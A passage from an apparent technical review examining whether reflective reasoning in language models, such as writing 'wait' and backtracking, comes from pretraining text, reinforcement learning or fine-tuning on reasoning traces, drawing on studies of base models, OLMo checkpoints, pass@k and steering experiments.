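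V3-Base already reflected on a fair number of the questions. Partway through answering one about the number of elements in the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave the formula (*n* + 1)!/[2!(*n* − 1)!], which correctly gives 120 for 15 rows. The stage direction doesn't help with counting, so the model almost certainly picked it up from human writing. The correct formula suggests that the model had also learned something useful along with the wording, though the published excerpt doesn't show whether it had made a mistake before the interruption.

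Other base models also reflected, but in different words. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "re-examine", which the DeepSeek models never used. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data explain this. If so, the models copied the wording of reflection from that data, but not necessarily the ability to reflect.

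The test is better at detecting reflection than at measuring how common it is. It counted a question if any of the eight answers contained reflection, so a model that reflected in only 10% of its answers would be counted as reflecting on about 57% of questions. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, but the most important result for the dispute about origins is that V3-Base reflected at all, because reward then had existing reflection to strengthen.

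Answers with reflection were not reliably more accurate than answers without it. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of the two groups. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

The reflection may still have been useful, because a model may reflect mostly when it is having difficulty. Suppose that a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without reflecting. On the other 30, it makes a mistake and notices it, but repairs it only half the time. Answers with reflection are then right 50% of the time and the rest 100% of the time, even though reflection has raised overall accuracy from 70% to 85%. To find out whether reflection helps, researchers need to add or remove it and see how the answers change.

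Liu and colleagues also showed that longer answers are poor evidence of reflection, because common versions of GRPO can lengthen answers for an unrelated reason. These versions divide each answer's effect on training by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, then trained a small Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy did not fall. Some of the increase in length that people have attributed to deeper thinking may therefore come from the training formula.

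### The same training on ten base models

If hard tasks alone produced reflection, the same RL should lead different base models to similar behaviour. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to ten base models from several families, without supervised fine-tuning first. They trained each model on about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no reward for format.

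They asked GPT-4o to identify four behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues' categories in the models' answers to olympiad problems: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumeration (working through possible cases). They chose this over counting reflection markers, which they consider only weakly related to reflection. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over several mathematics benchmarks.

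| Base model | Change in behaviour during RL | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% | 27.6% → 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold | 11.3% → 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | High from the start, little change | 40.3% → 55.2% |
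| Qwen-2.5-32B | High from the start, little change | 45.9% → 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Low throughout | 5.3% → 18.6% |

Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence for convergence. After training, it checked its first solution to one problem by substituting it into the original expression, found that it failed, wrote "let's try another possibility", and then reached the right answer. This is reflection in the full sense, and Zeng and colleagues say it emerged in this model "from scratch".

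That description is too strong for a model pretrained on human text, because RL may still be able to build on a behaviour that occurs at a rate close to zero. But the result shows that reward can make a rare behaviour common without any demonstrations during RL.

The Qwen models improved by about 15 percentage points with little change in how often they reflected, so higher accuracy doesn't require more reflection. Zeng and colleagues attribute their early reflection to the large amount of synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, in their pretraining. This fits the copying explanation. But reflection was common in both the Qwen models and Mistral-Small-24B by the end of training, despite their very different starting points, which could support the view that any hard enough task produces it. Mistral-7B-v0.1 fits that view less well. Its accuracy rose, mostly on easy problems,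 while many of its longer answers turned into incoherent text in several languages. It may have been too weak to check its work.

In these runs, training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model to solve by exploring, much as Ran-Milo and colleagues' analysis would predict. Zeng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on conventional worked solutions before RL limited the model's later exploration and suppressed advanced reasoning behaviour. This supports DeepSeek's claim that polished solutions can hinder learning.

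### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The rise of reflection in Mistral-Small-24B could mean the model gained a new ability, or that it made more use of one it already had. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* with a large *k* also counts problems the model can solve but rarely does.

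For example, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After RL, the model solves the easier one in 90% of attempts but never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model's pass@*k* | RL model's pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The RL model is much better than the base model for a user who wants one answer, but it solves fewer problems when both models get a hundred tries. This is because RL made the model more likely to produce some solutions the base model already produced, while some rare solutions were lost.

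*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern across several model families, RL methods, and tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when allowed a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many. The paper also measured how probable the RL-trained models' reasoning was under the base models, and found that the base models could already generate it. It concludes that RL-trained models' abilities come from their base models and do not exceed them. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces, by contrast, could add new patterns. If the conclusion about RL also holds for reflection, RL can make a model reflect more often only if its base model can already reflect.

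Large values of *k* can overstate a base model's ability, though, because more attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. On a test like AIME, 128 random guesses would include the right answer about 12% of the time, and sensible guesses would do so more often. One right answer among many attempts therefore does not prove that the model can solve the problem by reasoning.

It can be hard to distinguish a new ability from one that has become more frequent. If a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. RL has only made existing steps more frequent, yet the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. This is most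 likely on long tasks, which matter most to the convergence explanation. The finding that base models could already generate the RL models' reasoning suggests that this effect wasn't typical of the tests in the 2025 paper, but harder or longer tasks could give a different result.

Some results point the other way. A month before that paper appeared, Zeng and colleagues reported that RL-trained Mistral-Small-24B beat its base model by 13 to 30 percentage points at every *k* they tested, up to 128. During training, its accuracy with one attempt overtook the base model's accuracy with eight. They concluded that RL had improved the model's reasoning and not merely reordered its existing answers. This is good evidence that base models don't always catch up quickly as *k* grows. It is less conclusive about the base model's limits, because the base model might still catch up at a larger *k* and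 the comparison used only 70 problems from two competitions.

In a more recent reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues' gains from adding easier problems make this more plausible. A ceiling found with one set of training problems may therefore be partly due to the choice of problems.

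In short runs on familiar kinds of problem, RL seems mostly to make existing behaviour more frequent, but the evidence does not show that RL in general is limited to this.

### Why these runs cannot separate the two explanations

Neither outcome of the pass@*k* dispute would settle where reflection comes from. If base models already have the ability, they may have copied it from written corrections, or they may have developed it because predicting text is itself a hard task and detecting errors improves prediction. If RL adds abilities, it still builds them from steps the model learned from text. Under either explanation, RL should make reflection more common whenever it helps, so even a large increase like Mistral-Small-24B's is consistent with both.

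Larger runs have the same problem, because they also start from models trained on human text. *Ring-Zero* (2026) extends zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model and notes that larger models have richer knowledge and latent abilities from pretraining for RL to develop. Such a run may reveal behaviour that smaller ones don't, but the model also brings more from its pretraining into RL.

Even RL runs that use no human-written problems can depend on human text. In Absolute Zero, a system Anand and colleagues describe in their survey, a model sets its own tasks, checks the answers by running code, and learns from the resulting reward. But the model must already be able to write programs, which it learned to do from code that people wrote.

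To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change what the model learned before RL. They could apply the same RL to two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining text contained corrections. Or they could apply RL to a network that was never trained on human text, beginning with tasks easy enough for some of its attempts to earn a reward.

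## Reflection measured in base models and pretraining checkpoints

DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected before its reinforcement learning (RL) began, but testing one finished base model can't show when the behaviour first appeared. That requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tested 40 of the many checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI has published for its OLMo-2 models. They come from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, at points between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens into pretraining. All 40 are labelled "stage 1", so they should predate any mid-training, fine-tuning or RL.

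### Planting errors in a chain of thought

Base models rarely reflect unprompted, so Essential AI prompted each checkpoint with a question, then a chain of thought that ended in a wrong answer, then the word "Wait,". The checkpoint continued the text, and a program scored its final answer.

The researchers built faulty reasoning for school mathematics problems from correct worked solutions. DeepSeek-V3 turned each solution into a short computer program, introduced an error, and turned the result back into prose. It used seven kinds of error, such as multiplying a starting quantity, changing an arithmetic operation, leaving out a necessary step or adding a pointless one. Applying all seven to the 1,319 problems in GSM8K gave 9,233 faulty solutions. The researchers discarded 163 of these because the final answer hadn't changed.

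The other datasets needed different methods. For the programming tasks, the researchers ran the code to confirm that an answer was wrong, then had GPT-4o write a chain of thought leading to it. They removed any chain that contained the right answer or an admission of a mistake. For the trivia questions, instead of reasoning, they used a misleading passage on a similar subject with the answer to a different question attached.

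| Dataset | Task | Items with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 kinds of logic, language and mathematics question | 6,511 |
| CruxEval-I | Find an input that gives a stated output from a Python function | 605 |
| CruxEval-O | Predict the output of a Python function | 704 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 9,070 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | A cleaned-up version of GSM8K | 8,223 |
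| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 2,961 |

In one test problem, Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The planted reasoning correctly calculates $80 for the radiator and $150 for the labour, but then gives the total as $80. After 353 billion tokens of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote that 80 was not the answer and that the mechanic had been left out, then reached the correct total of $230.

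To test self-reflection, the researchers replaced the planted reasoning with the checkpoint's own wrong answer. They kept only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrong, so that all of those checkpoints faced the same set. This left far fewer questions. GSM8K-Platinum had 113 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

DeepSeek-V3 then judged whether each output explicitly recognised an error. Changing the automated judge can reverse a trend in such measurements, so Essential AI compared its judge with human annotators on 360 outputs from three datasets. The annotators agreed with 95% to 100% of the judge's positive labels (its precision), but the judge found only 61% to 76% of the outputs that the annotators considered reflective (its recall). The reported rates of explicit reflection are therefore probably too low.

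### Correcting planted errors and correcting its own

Testing 40 checkpoints on six datasets gives 240 pairs of checkpoint and dataset. In 231 of them, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error, and all nine failures were on CruxEval-I. When the errors were the checkpoints' own, they recovered from at least one in 154 pairs. The paper describes this as success in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but it is the share of pairs with at least one success. Both counts require only one success per pair, so a checkpoint that corrected one planted error out of 8,223 would count the same as one that corrected most of them.

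The trends are more informative. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfectly straight upward line, and 0 no linear trend. Essential AI estimated the computation as 6*nt*, where *n* is the number of parameters and *t* the number of training tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model after 3.9 trillion tokens, this comes to about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

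| Dataset | Planted errors: accuracy | Planted errors: explicit reflection | Own errors: accuracy | Own errors: explicit reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval-I | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval-O | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

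Checkpoints with more pretraining objected more often, whether the errors were planted or their own. They also got more answers right when the errors were planted, but with their own errors, accuracy mostly rose much less consistently. The correlations measure how consistently these rates rose, not how much. The 40 checkpoints come from only three training runs, so they are not 40 independent pieces of evidence.

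Essential AI suggests that models learn to notice their errors before they learn to correct them. They may also learn the wording of an objection before they learn to find a fault. The checkpoint that solved the radiator problem also received a problem about flagstones, with planted reasoning that ended in the answer 0.0375 trucks for a delivery. The model objected that this was not a whole number and "rounded" it to 0.037 trucks. The right answer is 3. The paper lists this among its examples of explicit reflection. Another checkpoint responded to a trivia question with "Wait, what? I thought it was Louisiana?", which reads like a comment from an internet forum.

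The two tests don't give a fair comparison of how well models repair their own errors and errors from elsewhere. The self-reflection test used only questions that every checkpoint of that size had failed, so they were unusually hard. The planted reasoning also contained much of a correct solution. In the radiator problem, the model only had to add two numbers that were already on the page, whereas its own failed attempt at a hard problem may contain nothing useful. The copying explanation could predict that models would do better on the planted errors, because Essential AI designed them to resemble human ones, but better results on that test aren't good evidence for it.

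### What the word "Wait" contributes

The trigger supplies the form of reflection and strongly suggests its use, much as in the raspberry example. To measure its effect, Essential AI repeated the GSM8K-Platinum test with no trigger (condition A) and with "Wait, I made a mistake" (condition B). Even without a trigger, accuracy rose during pretraining, so the models were not entirely dependent on the hint. Condition B gave the highest accuracy. The researchers found that accuracy with plain "Wait," closely followed a weighted average:

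accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *b* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

Here *e* is the share of outputs with explicit reflection after "Wait,", *b* is accuracy in condition B, and *a* is the share of questions the model answers correctly in condition A without naming an error.

Suppose *b* is 50% and *a* is 20%. A checkpoint that reflects explicitly in 30% of its outputs would get 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29% of the answers right. If a later checkpoint reflects in 70% of its outputs and nothing else changes, its accuracy rises to 41%. The later checkpoint is no better at repairing an error once told about it, but it more often treats "Wait," as a sign that there is one. In the terms of the mixed view, it uses reflection more often with the same ability. In the real data, both use and ability probably improved, since accuracy also rose with no trigger.

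The formula describes the results, but fitting it does not prove that naming an error causes the model to fix it. The experiment varied the words in the prompt, so it shows that those words raise accuracy. The model may name errors more readily on some questions than others, and the researchers didn't control that.

### Missing controls

The most serious gap in this test is that it uses only wrong chains of thought. A model that objected to everything would have a perfect rate of explicit reflection. Under Yu and colleagues' condition, checking helps only if the model rejects wrong steps more often than right ones, and Essential AI measured only how models respond to wrong ones. On the seven kinds of BIG-Bench Hard question with two possible answers, a model could even score 100% by always reversing the answer it was given. Placing "Wait," after correct reasoning as well would show whether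 the model can tell correct reasoning from wrong.

The measure of implicit reflection is also lenient, since it counts a model as reflecting when it ignores the planted passage and answers a trivia question from memory. Models learn more facts during pretraining, so their implicit reflection score can rise even if their ability to examine reasoning doesn't. This may be why the correlation between implicit reflection and pretraining was strongest on TriviaQA, at 0.62. On the two GSM8K datasets, the correlation was about zero, and nearly all the improvement came with explicit reflection.

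Explicit reflection can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one problem, Toby must be at the airport in 60 minutes, needs 30 minutes to finish a book, and has a 10-minute journey. The 13-billion-parameter model first answered that he would be 30 minutes early. After "Wait,", it subtracted the journey from "the 30 minutes we calculated" and got 20, which is correct. But those 30 minutes were the reading time, and the answer was right only because the time left after reading was also 30 minutes.

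A further experiment, which did not have the checkpoints generate text, compared the probabilities they assigned to the right and wrong answers when each was placed directly after faulty reasoning. All the models tended to assign the wrong answer a higher probability, although the gap shrank during pretraining and nearly disappeared at some checkpoints of the largest model. One would expect training on next-token prediction to make the wrong answer more probable, because people who have made a mistake usually write the answer that follows from it.

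### Rare reflection in a small base model

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for reflection without adding a trigger. They gave 500 mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, and searched its answers for "wait", "reconsider", "recheck" and similar words. They found reflection in about 0.6% of the answers, which is about three answers if the model answered each problem once.

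The printed example is weak evidence of ability. The problem asks for the first term of a sequence whose thirteenth term is 2016. Step 8 of the model's answer is headed "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", but its final answer is 2, and the correct answer is 504. The keyword search shows that the model sometimes writes about reconsidering, but not that doing so helps it.

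Zhu and colleagues then tried to separate the tendency to reflect from the ability to solve the problem. They took answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related reasoning model trained on R1's reasoning traces. They cut each answer off just before the model wrote a word such as "wait", and let the base model continue. The base model now reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the reasoning model.

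This shows that a base model can reflect far more often in a suitable context, but the context contained two kinds of cue. One is a real problem in the reasoning, such as the attempt to divide 3 by 0 just before "Wait" in one trace. The other is the traces' conversational style, with openings such as "Okay, so I need to", which may make a base model likely to write "wait" whether or not anything is wrong. Researchers could separate the two effects by cutting the same traces at points where the reasoning model did not reflect and measuring how often the base model reflects there.

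### Hidden states before reflection

A model might notice an error without writing anything about it, so researchers have also examined models' internal activity. For every token, each layer of a model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. Zhu and colleagues collected the hidden states at the last token before a reflection marker, often a full stop, and compared them with hidden states at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. In a two-dimensional projection, the two groups overlapped in early layers but formed separate clusters in later ones, for both the base model and the reasoning model.

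The separation in the base model suggests that pretraining had taught it to distinguish these contexts, even though it seldom reflected. But by the last layers, any language model must represent which words are likely to come next, so a state that leads to "wait" should differ from one that doesn't. The difference might track errors, or only the sort of text in which people write "wait".

Researchers can test the effect of such a difference by steering. They subtract the average hidden state of one group from that of the other, then add some of the result to the hidden states while the model writes. Zhu and colleagues used steering to raise the accuracy of a larger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the 500 mathematics problems from about 45% to 57%, and its answers became twice as long. Forcing the same model to continue with "wait" raised accuracy to only 46%. Steering slightly lowered accuracy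 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the steered models reflected, so some of the gain may have come from other kinds of longer working.

### A direction that works only after fine-tuning

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran a more revealing steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. They had the base model read the reasoning model's traces and averaged its hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They then subtracted the overall average to get a direction that came entirely from the base model's hidden states.

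When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the reasoning model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A similar direction taken from the reasoning model (cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical) had about the same effect. The base model never backtracked with either direction. Ward and colleagues also checked that the base model's direction did not simply make words like "wait" more probable, which suggests that it represented something more abstract.

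Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The experiment doesn't identify the signal, which might be something like uncertainty or the end of a line of thought. This would fit a combination of the two explanations, in which pretraining produces an internal sign of trouble and the model then learns from demonstrations to respond to it with "wait".

Ward and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their evidence. They studied only one pair of models. The direction was often present when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did, so it can be only part of the mechanism. Their count of "wait" and "hmm" may also have missed some reflection in the base model, since base models can use other words, such as "Reconsider" in the answer that Zhu and colleagues print. Missed reflection could partly explain the apparent disagreement with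 Zhu and colleagues, whose steering did change the behaviour of base models. The two groups also used different models and measured different things, so both results could be right.

Fine-tuning also seems to add signals that the base model lacks. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, broke the hidden states of the same two models down into 32,768 features and sorted these into ones found in the base model, in the reasoning model, or in both. They then picked out the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Both groups contained many features shared by the two models and some found only in the reasoning model. The reasoning-only features were more common among those that lowered the probability, so learning to reflect may include learning when to stop reflecting. They caution that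 the sorting is imperfect.

They also steered the reasoning model with four of these features on 100 mathematics problems. All four made its answers longer, by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% with three of them and fell to 61% with the fourth.

### How much of a reasoning model a base model can reproduce

Venhoff and colleagues asked more broadly how much steering can narrow the gap between a base model and a reasoning model. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories based on its hidden states, and trained one steering direction in the base model for each category. They then ran both models together. The base model wrote the text, and wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which direction to apply.

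They measured success as the share of the gap that the steered model recovered:

(steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

On one mathematics test, a base model scored 61.1%, the steered version 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so steering recovered about 60% of the gap. Across three tests, steering recovered an average of roughly 76% of the gap for four models trained only with RL, and about 11% for five models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Steering in random directions made the base model worse, so the choice of directions mattered.

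Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while fine-tuning on traces also teaches it new mechanisms. This agrees with the evidence that RL mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent. They acknowledge that the figure for fine-tuned models could also be low because their method is bad at finding the right directions.

The 76% does not measure reflection. For two of the four RL-trained models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the lists of categories include planning, recalling formulas and doing calculations, but nothing for checking or backtracking. Most of the recovered accuracy in those models must have come from something other than reflection. The largest pair provides better evidence. On a problem about the coefficients of a quadratic, the steered base model checked its first estimate, judged it too low, tried other values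 and reached the correct answer of 17, while the unsteered model got it wrong. So a base model can reflect usefully with the right steering, but in this setup the timing came from a trained reasoning model.

### Why early reflection fits both explanations

Together, these experiments make it very unlikely that reflection begins with RL. OLMo-2 models corrected planted errors long before pretraining ended, and the other base models had internal signals that training could build on. But pretraining involves both human examples of reflection and a hard task, so either explanation would predict an early start.

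Even the earliest checkpoint had trained on 38 billion tokens, enough to include many corrections it could copy. Essential AI was surprised by how much explicit self-reflection came from training on ordinary web text, and left it to future work to find which kinds of text were responsible.

Prediction could also produce some of the ability without any corrections to copy. Working out what the next line of a calculation should be helps a model predict it, and a model that can do this has a way to tell when a written line is wrong. This is a version of the convergence explanation in which the hard task is prediction itself. It explains noticing errors better than correcting them. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what the author wrote, so it rewards predicting a correction only where the author made one. If the author didn't notice the mistake, the best prediction is that the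 text will carry on with it.

Pretraining a model for longer doesn't show whether it copies reflection from human text or learns it because the task is hard, since the model both reads more corrections and gets better at prediction. Comparing a small model with a large one trained on the same text holds the number of corrections constant, but the large model may be better at learning from rare examples. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know which examples of reflection a model has read, or change those examples.

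## Where the word "wait" enters open models' training

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check which examples of reflection a model was trained on. A few publish the data along with copies of the model from each stage of training. Kou and colleagues used such releases to find out when models start producing "wait", the best-known reflection marker. Using the word doesn't show that a model can reflect, but researchers can count it the same way at every stage.

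### Counting one word

The researchers gave each model problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, sampled several answers to each, and counted "wait" in every spelling. They report its frequency per 1,000 tokens of output and treat the word as near absent below 0.05, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens. Their survey covers 120 endpoints, meaning released or final models, and records what is known about how each was trained.

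Kou and colleagues count a zero-RL run as having introduced "wait" if the base model was below 0.05, the final model is at or above it, and the difference is too large to be sampling noise. They fixed this rule before evaluating other groups' zero-RL models. Later they added a second rule, which excluded runs whose published accuracy they couldn't come close to reproducing and runs in which many answers hit the length limit. Adding a rule after seeing some results can bias a count, but here it made little difference. "Wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 remaining runs, and in 22 of 23 without the second rule.

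### Zero-RL on base models without the word

The 18 runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, almost always without "wait". The table shows four runs that fit this pattern and the one exception.

| Zero-RL run | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, on Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
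| GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% → 76.0% | below 0.01 → 0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, on Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| GRPO on Qwen3-4B | 41.2% → 84.1% | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| General-Reasoner, on Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |

Some of these gains look larger than they are, because a base model may do badly with the prompt its RL run uses. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt but 50.4% with another. Even so, the trained model scored 91.4%, far above either, and wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens.

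The Qwen2.5-Math models very occasionally wrote "wait" before RL, so RL could have reinforced those few instances. But after 400 steps, the word no longer appeared in the sampled answers.

The exception, General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B, is harder to interpret. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and RL raised the rate more than a hundredfold. The word mostly introduced corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The increase held up under repeated sampling with different settings, which gave rates between 0.14 and 0.37. The larger Qwen3-14B, trained with the same recipe, ended at 0.04, just under the threshold. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to Qwen3-4B, the rate reached 0.08 partway through training and then fell back.

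They suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that data contained reasoning traces. If it did, RL brought out a word the model had already learned from those traces. If it didn't, RL took a very rare word from ordinary text and made it common in the model's output, as DeepSeek claimed happened with R1-Zero.

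The other 17 runs are good evidence that a model can become much better at mathematics without writing "wait", but not that it does so without reflecting. In the run on Mistral-Small-24B, Zeng and colleagues saw verification and backtracking become common, but a search for "wait" found only 7 matches in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine uses came after the final answer.

Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes for "wait" in their three runs on Qwen2.5-Math models. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" hardly ever appeared. Nearly all the openers they found were "however", which can introduce a change of mind or an ordinary contrast. Their list also leaves out "re-evaluate" and "re-examine", which Liu and colleagues found typical of Qwen2.5 base models.

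The convergence explanation doesn't predict any particular English word, so the absence of "wait" is only weak evidence against it. The absence is stronger evidence against concluding from the word's rise in one run that RL generally produces it from scratch. The runs also cover only English mathematics problems and models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all far smaller than R1-Zero.

### The stages that bring the word in

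Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, usually introduced the word "wait". Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from base models that did not use the word, 13 came to use it, and the group's median rate was 3.54 uses per 1,000 tokens.

The count of 13 uses a threshold of 0.5 occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, ten times the threshold for the zero-RL runs. The fourteenth model, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. Applying either threshold to both groups makes the contrast slightly sharper. At 0.05, all 14 fine-tuned models and 1 of the 18 zero-RL runs count as using the word. At 0.5, 13 of the fine-tuned models and none of the zero-RL runs do.

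The NVIDIA model opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that models pick up whichever markers their traces contain. The model used "but" 98 times per 1,000 tokens, so some of its output was probably repetitive.

Comparing models with the same base removes differences in pretraining. Qwen2.5-32B almost never writes "wait", and neither does Open-Reasoner-Zero, the zero-RL model made from it. A version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces writes it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL starting from a fine-tuned model, writes it 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens.

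In other models, "wait" enters training before any fine-tuning. OLMo-3 is the clearest case because the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every stage.

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| After training on long documents (the finished base model) | 51.2% | 4.94 |

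The hundredfold jump during mid-training starts from a weak baseline. A model that solves almost none of the problems may hardly be attempting them, in which case it would have little reason to write "wait". Part of the jump may come from learning to write out solutions at all.

Human annotators judged that 2 of 27 examples of "wait" from the pretraining stage were reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from mid-training. Multiplying these shares by the overall rates of "wait" suggests that reflective uses rose from about 0.003 to about 2.2 per 1,000 tokens. The estimate is rough because there are so few examples, but the jump is far too large to come from sampling error.

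A model that rarely writes "wait" can still respond to it. The base model of OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model from the same institute, writes the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, but OLMo-2 checkpoints corrected planted errors when Essential AI supplied the word.

### What OLMo-3 read during mid-training

The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the model's training data at each stage. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic documents and code. Mid-training used another 100 billion tokens, including about 8.3 billion in nine sets of "thinking" data, all of which the report labels as synthetic.

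| Thinking data | Tokens | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about mathematics and code problems | 840 million | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models |
| Tasks with answers that a program can check | 159 million | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
| Edited version of the OpenMathReasoning dataset | 850 million | GPT-4.1 did the editing |
| QwQ traces | 1.87 billion | QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team |
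| Gemini traces | 246 million | Gemini, a Google model |
| Three other existing collections | 4.37 billion | Various sources |

Some of this data was meant to teach reflection. For the first set, the developers chose seven abilities, including self-evaluation and backtracking, and designed tasks to train each one. In the "error recovery" tasks, the trace must contain a mistake and show how to recover from it. The developers had o4-mini annotate each problem with common pitfalls and used these as material for the mistakes. They explain that earlier research had linked verification and backtracking in base models to better results in RL.

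OLMo-3's base model is therefore a base model only in that it hasn't yet gone through fine-tuning or RL. It has already been trained on millions of machine-written solutions, many of which presumably contain reflection. A zero-RL run that starts from it can show what reward does to existing reflection, but not whether reward would produce reflection in a model that had none.

Mid-training also changed many other things, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the thinking data brought in "wait". For example, the mixture included more than 19 billion tokens of other synthetic mathematics. Kou and colleagues therefore describe their evidence about origins as observational.

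*OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo-2's mid-training mixture also contained synthetic mathematics written by GPT-4o and a Qwen model. *Olmo 3* reports reusing that mathematics and describes the inclusion of thinking traces as more intentional than before. Since OLMo-2 rarely writes "wait", machine-written mathematics alone is probably not enough to make the word common. But OLMo-2 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for this comparison to be a controlled experiment.

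The Allen Institute compared two mid-training runs of the same length, one with thinking traces and instruction data and the other with neither. Including both raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Counting how often each model writes "wait" would test the word's origin much more directly than comparing benchmark scores.

### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited "wait"

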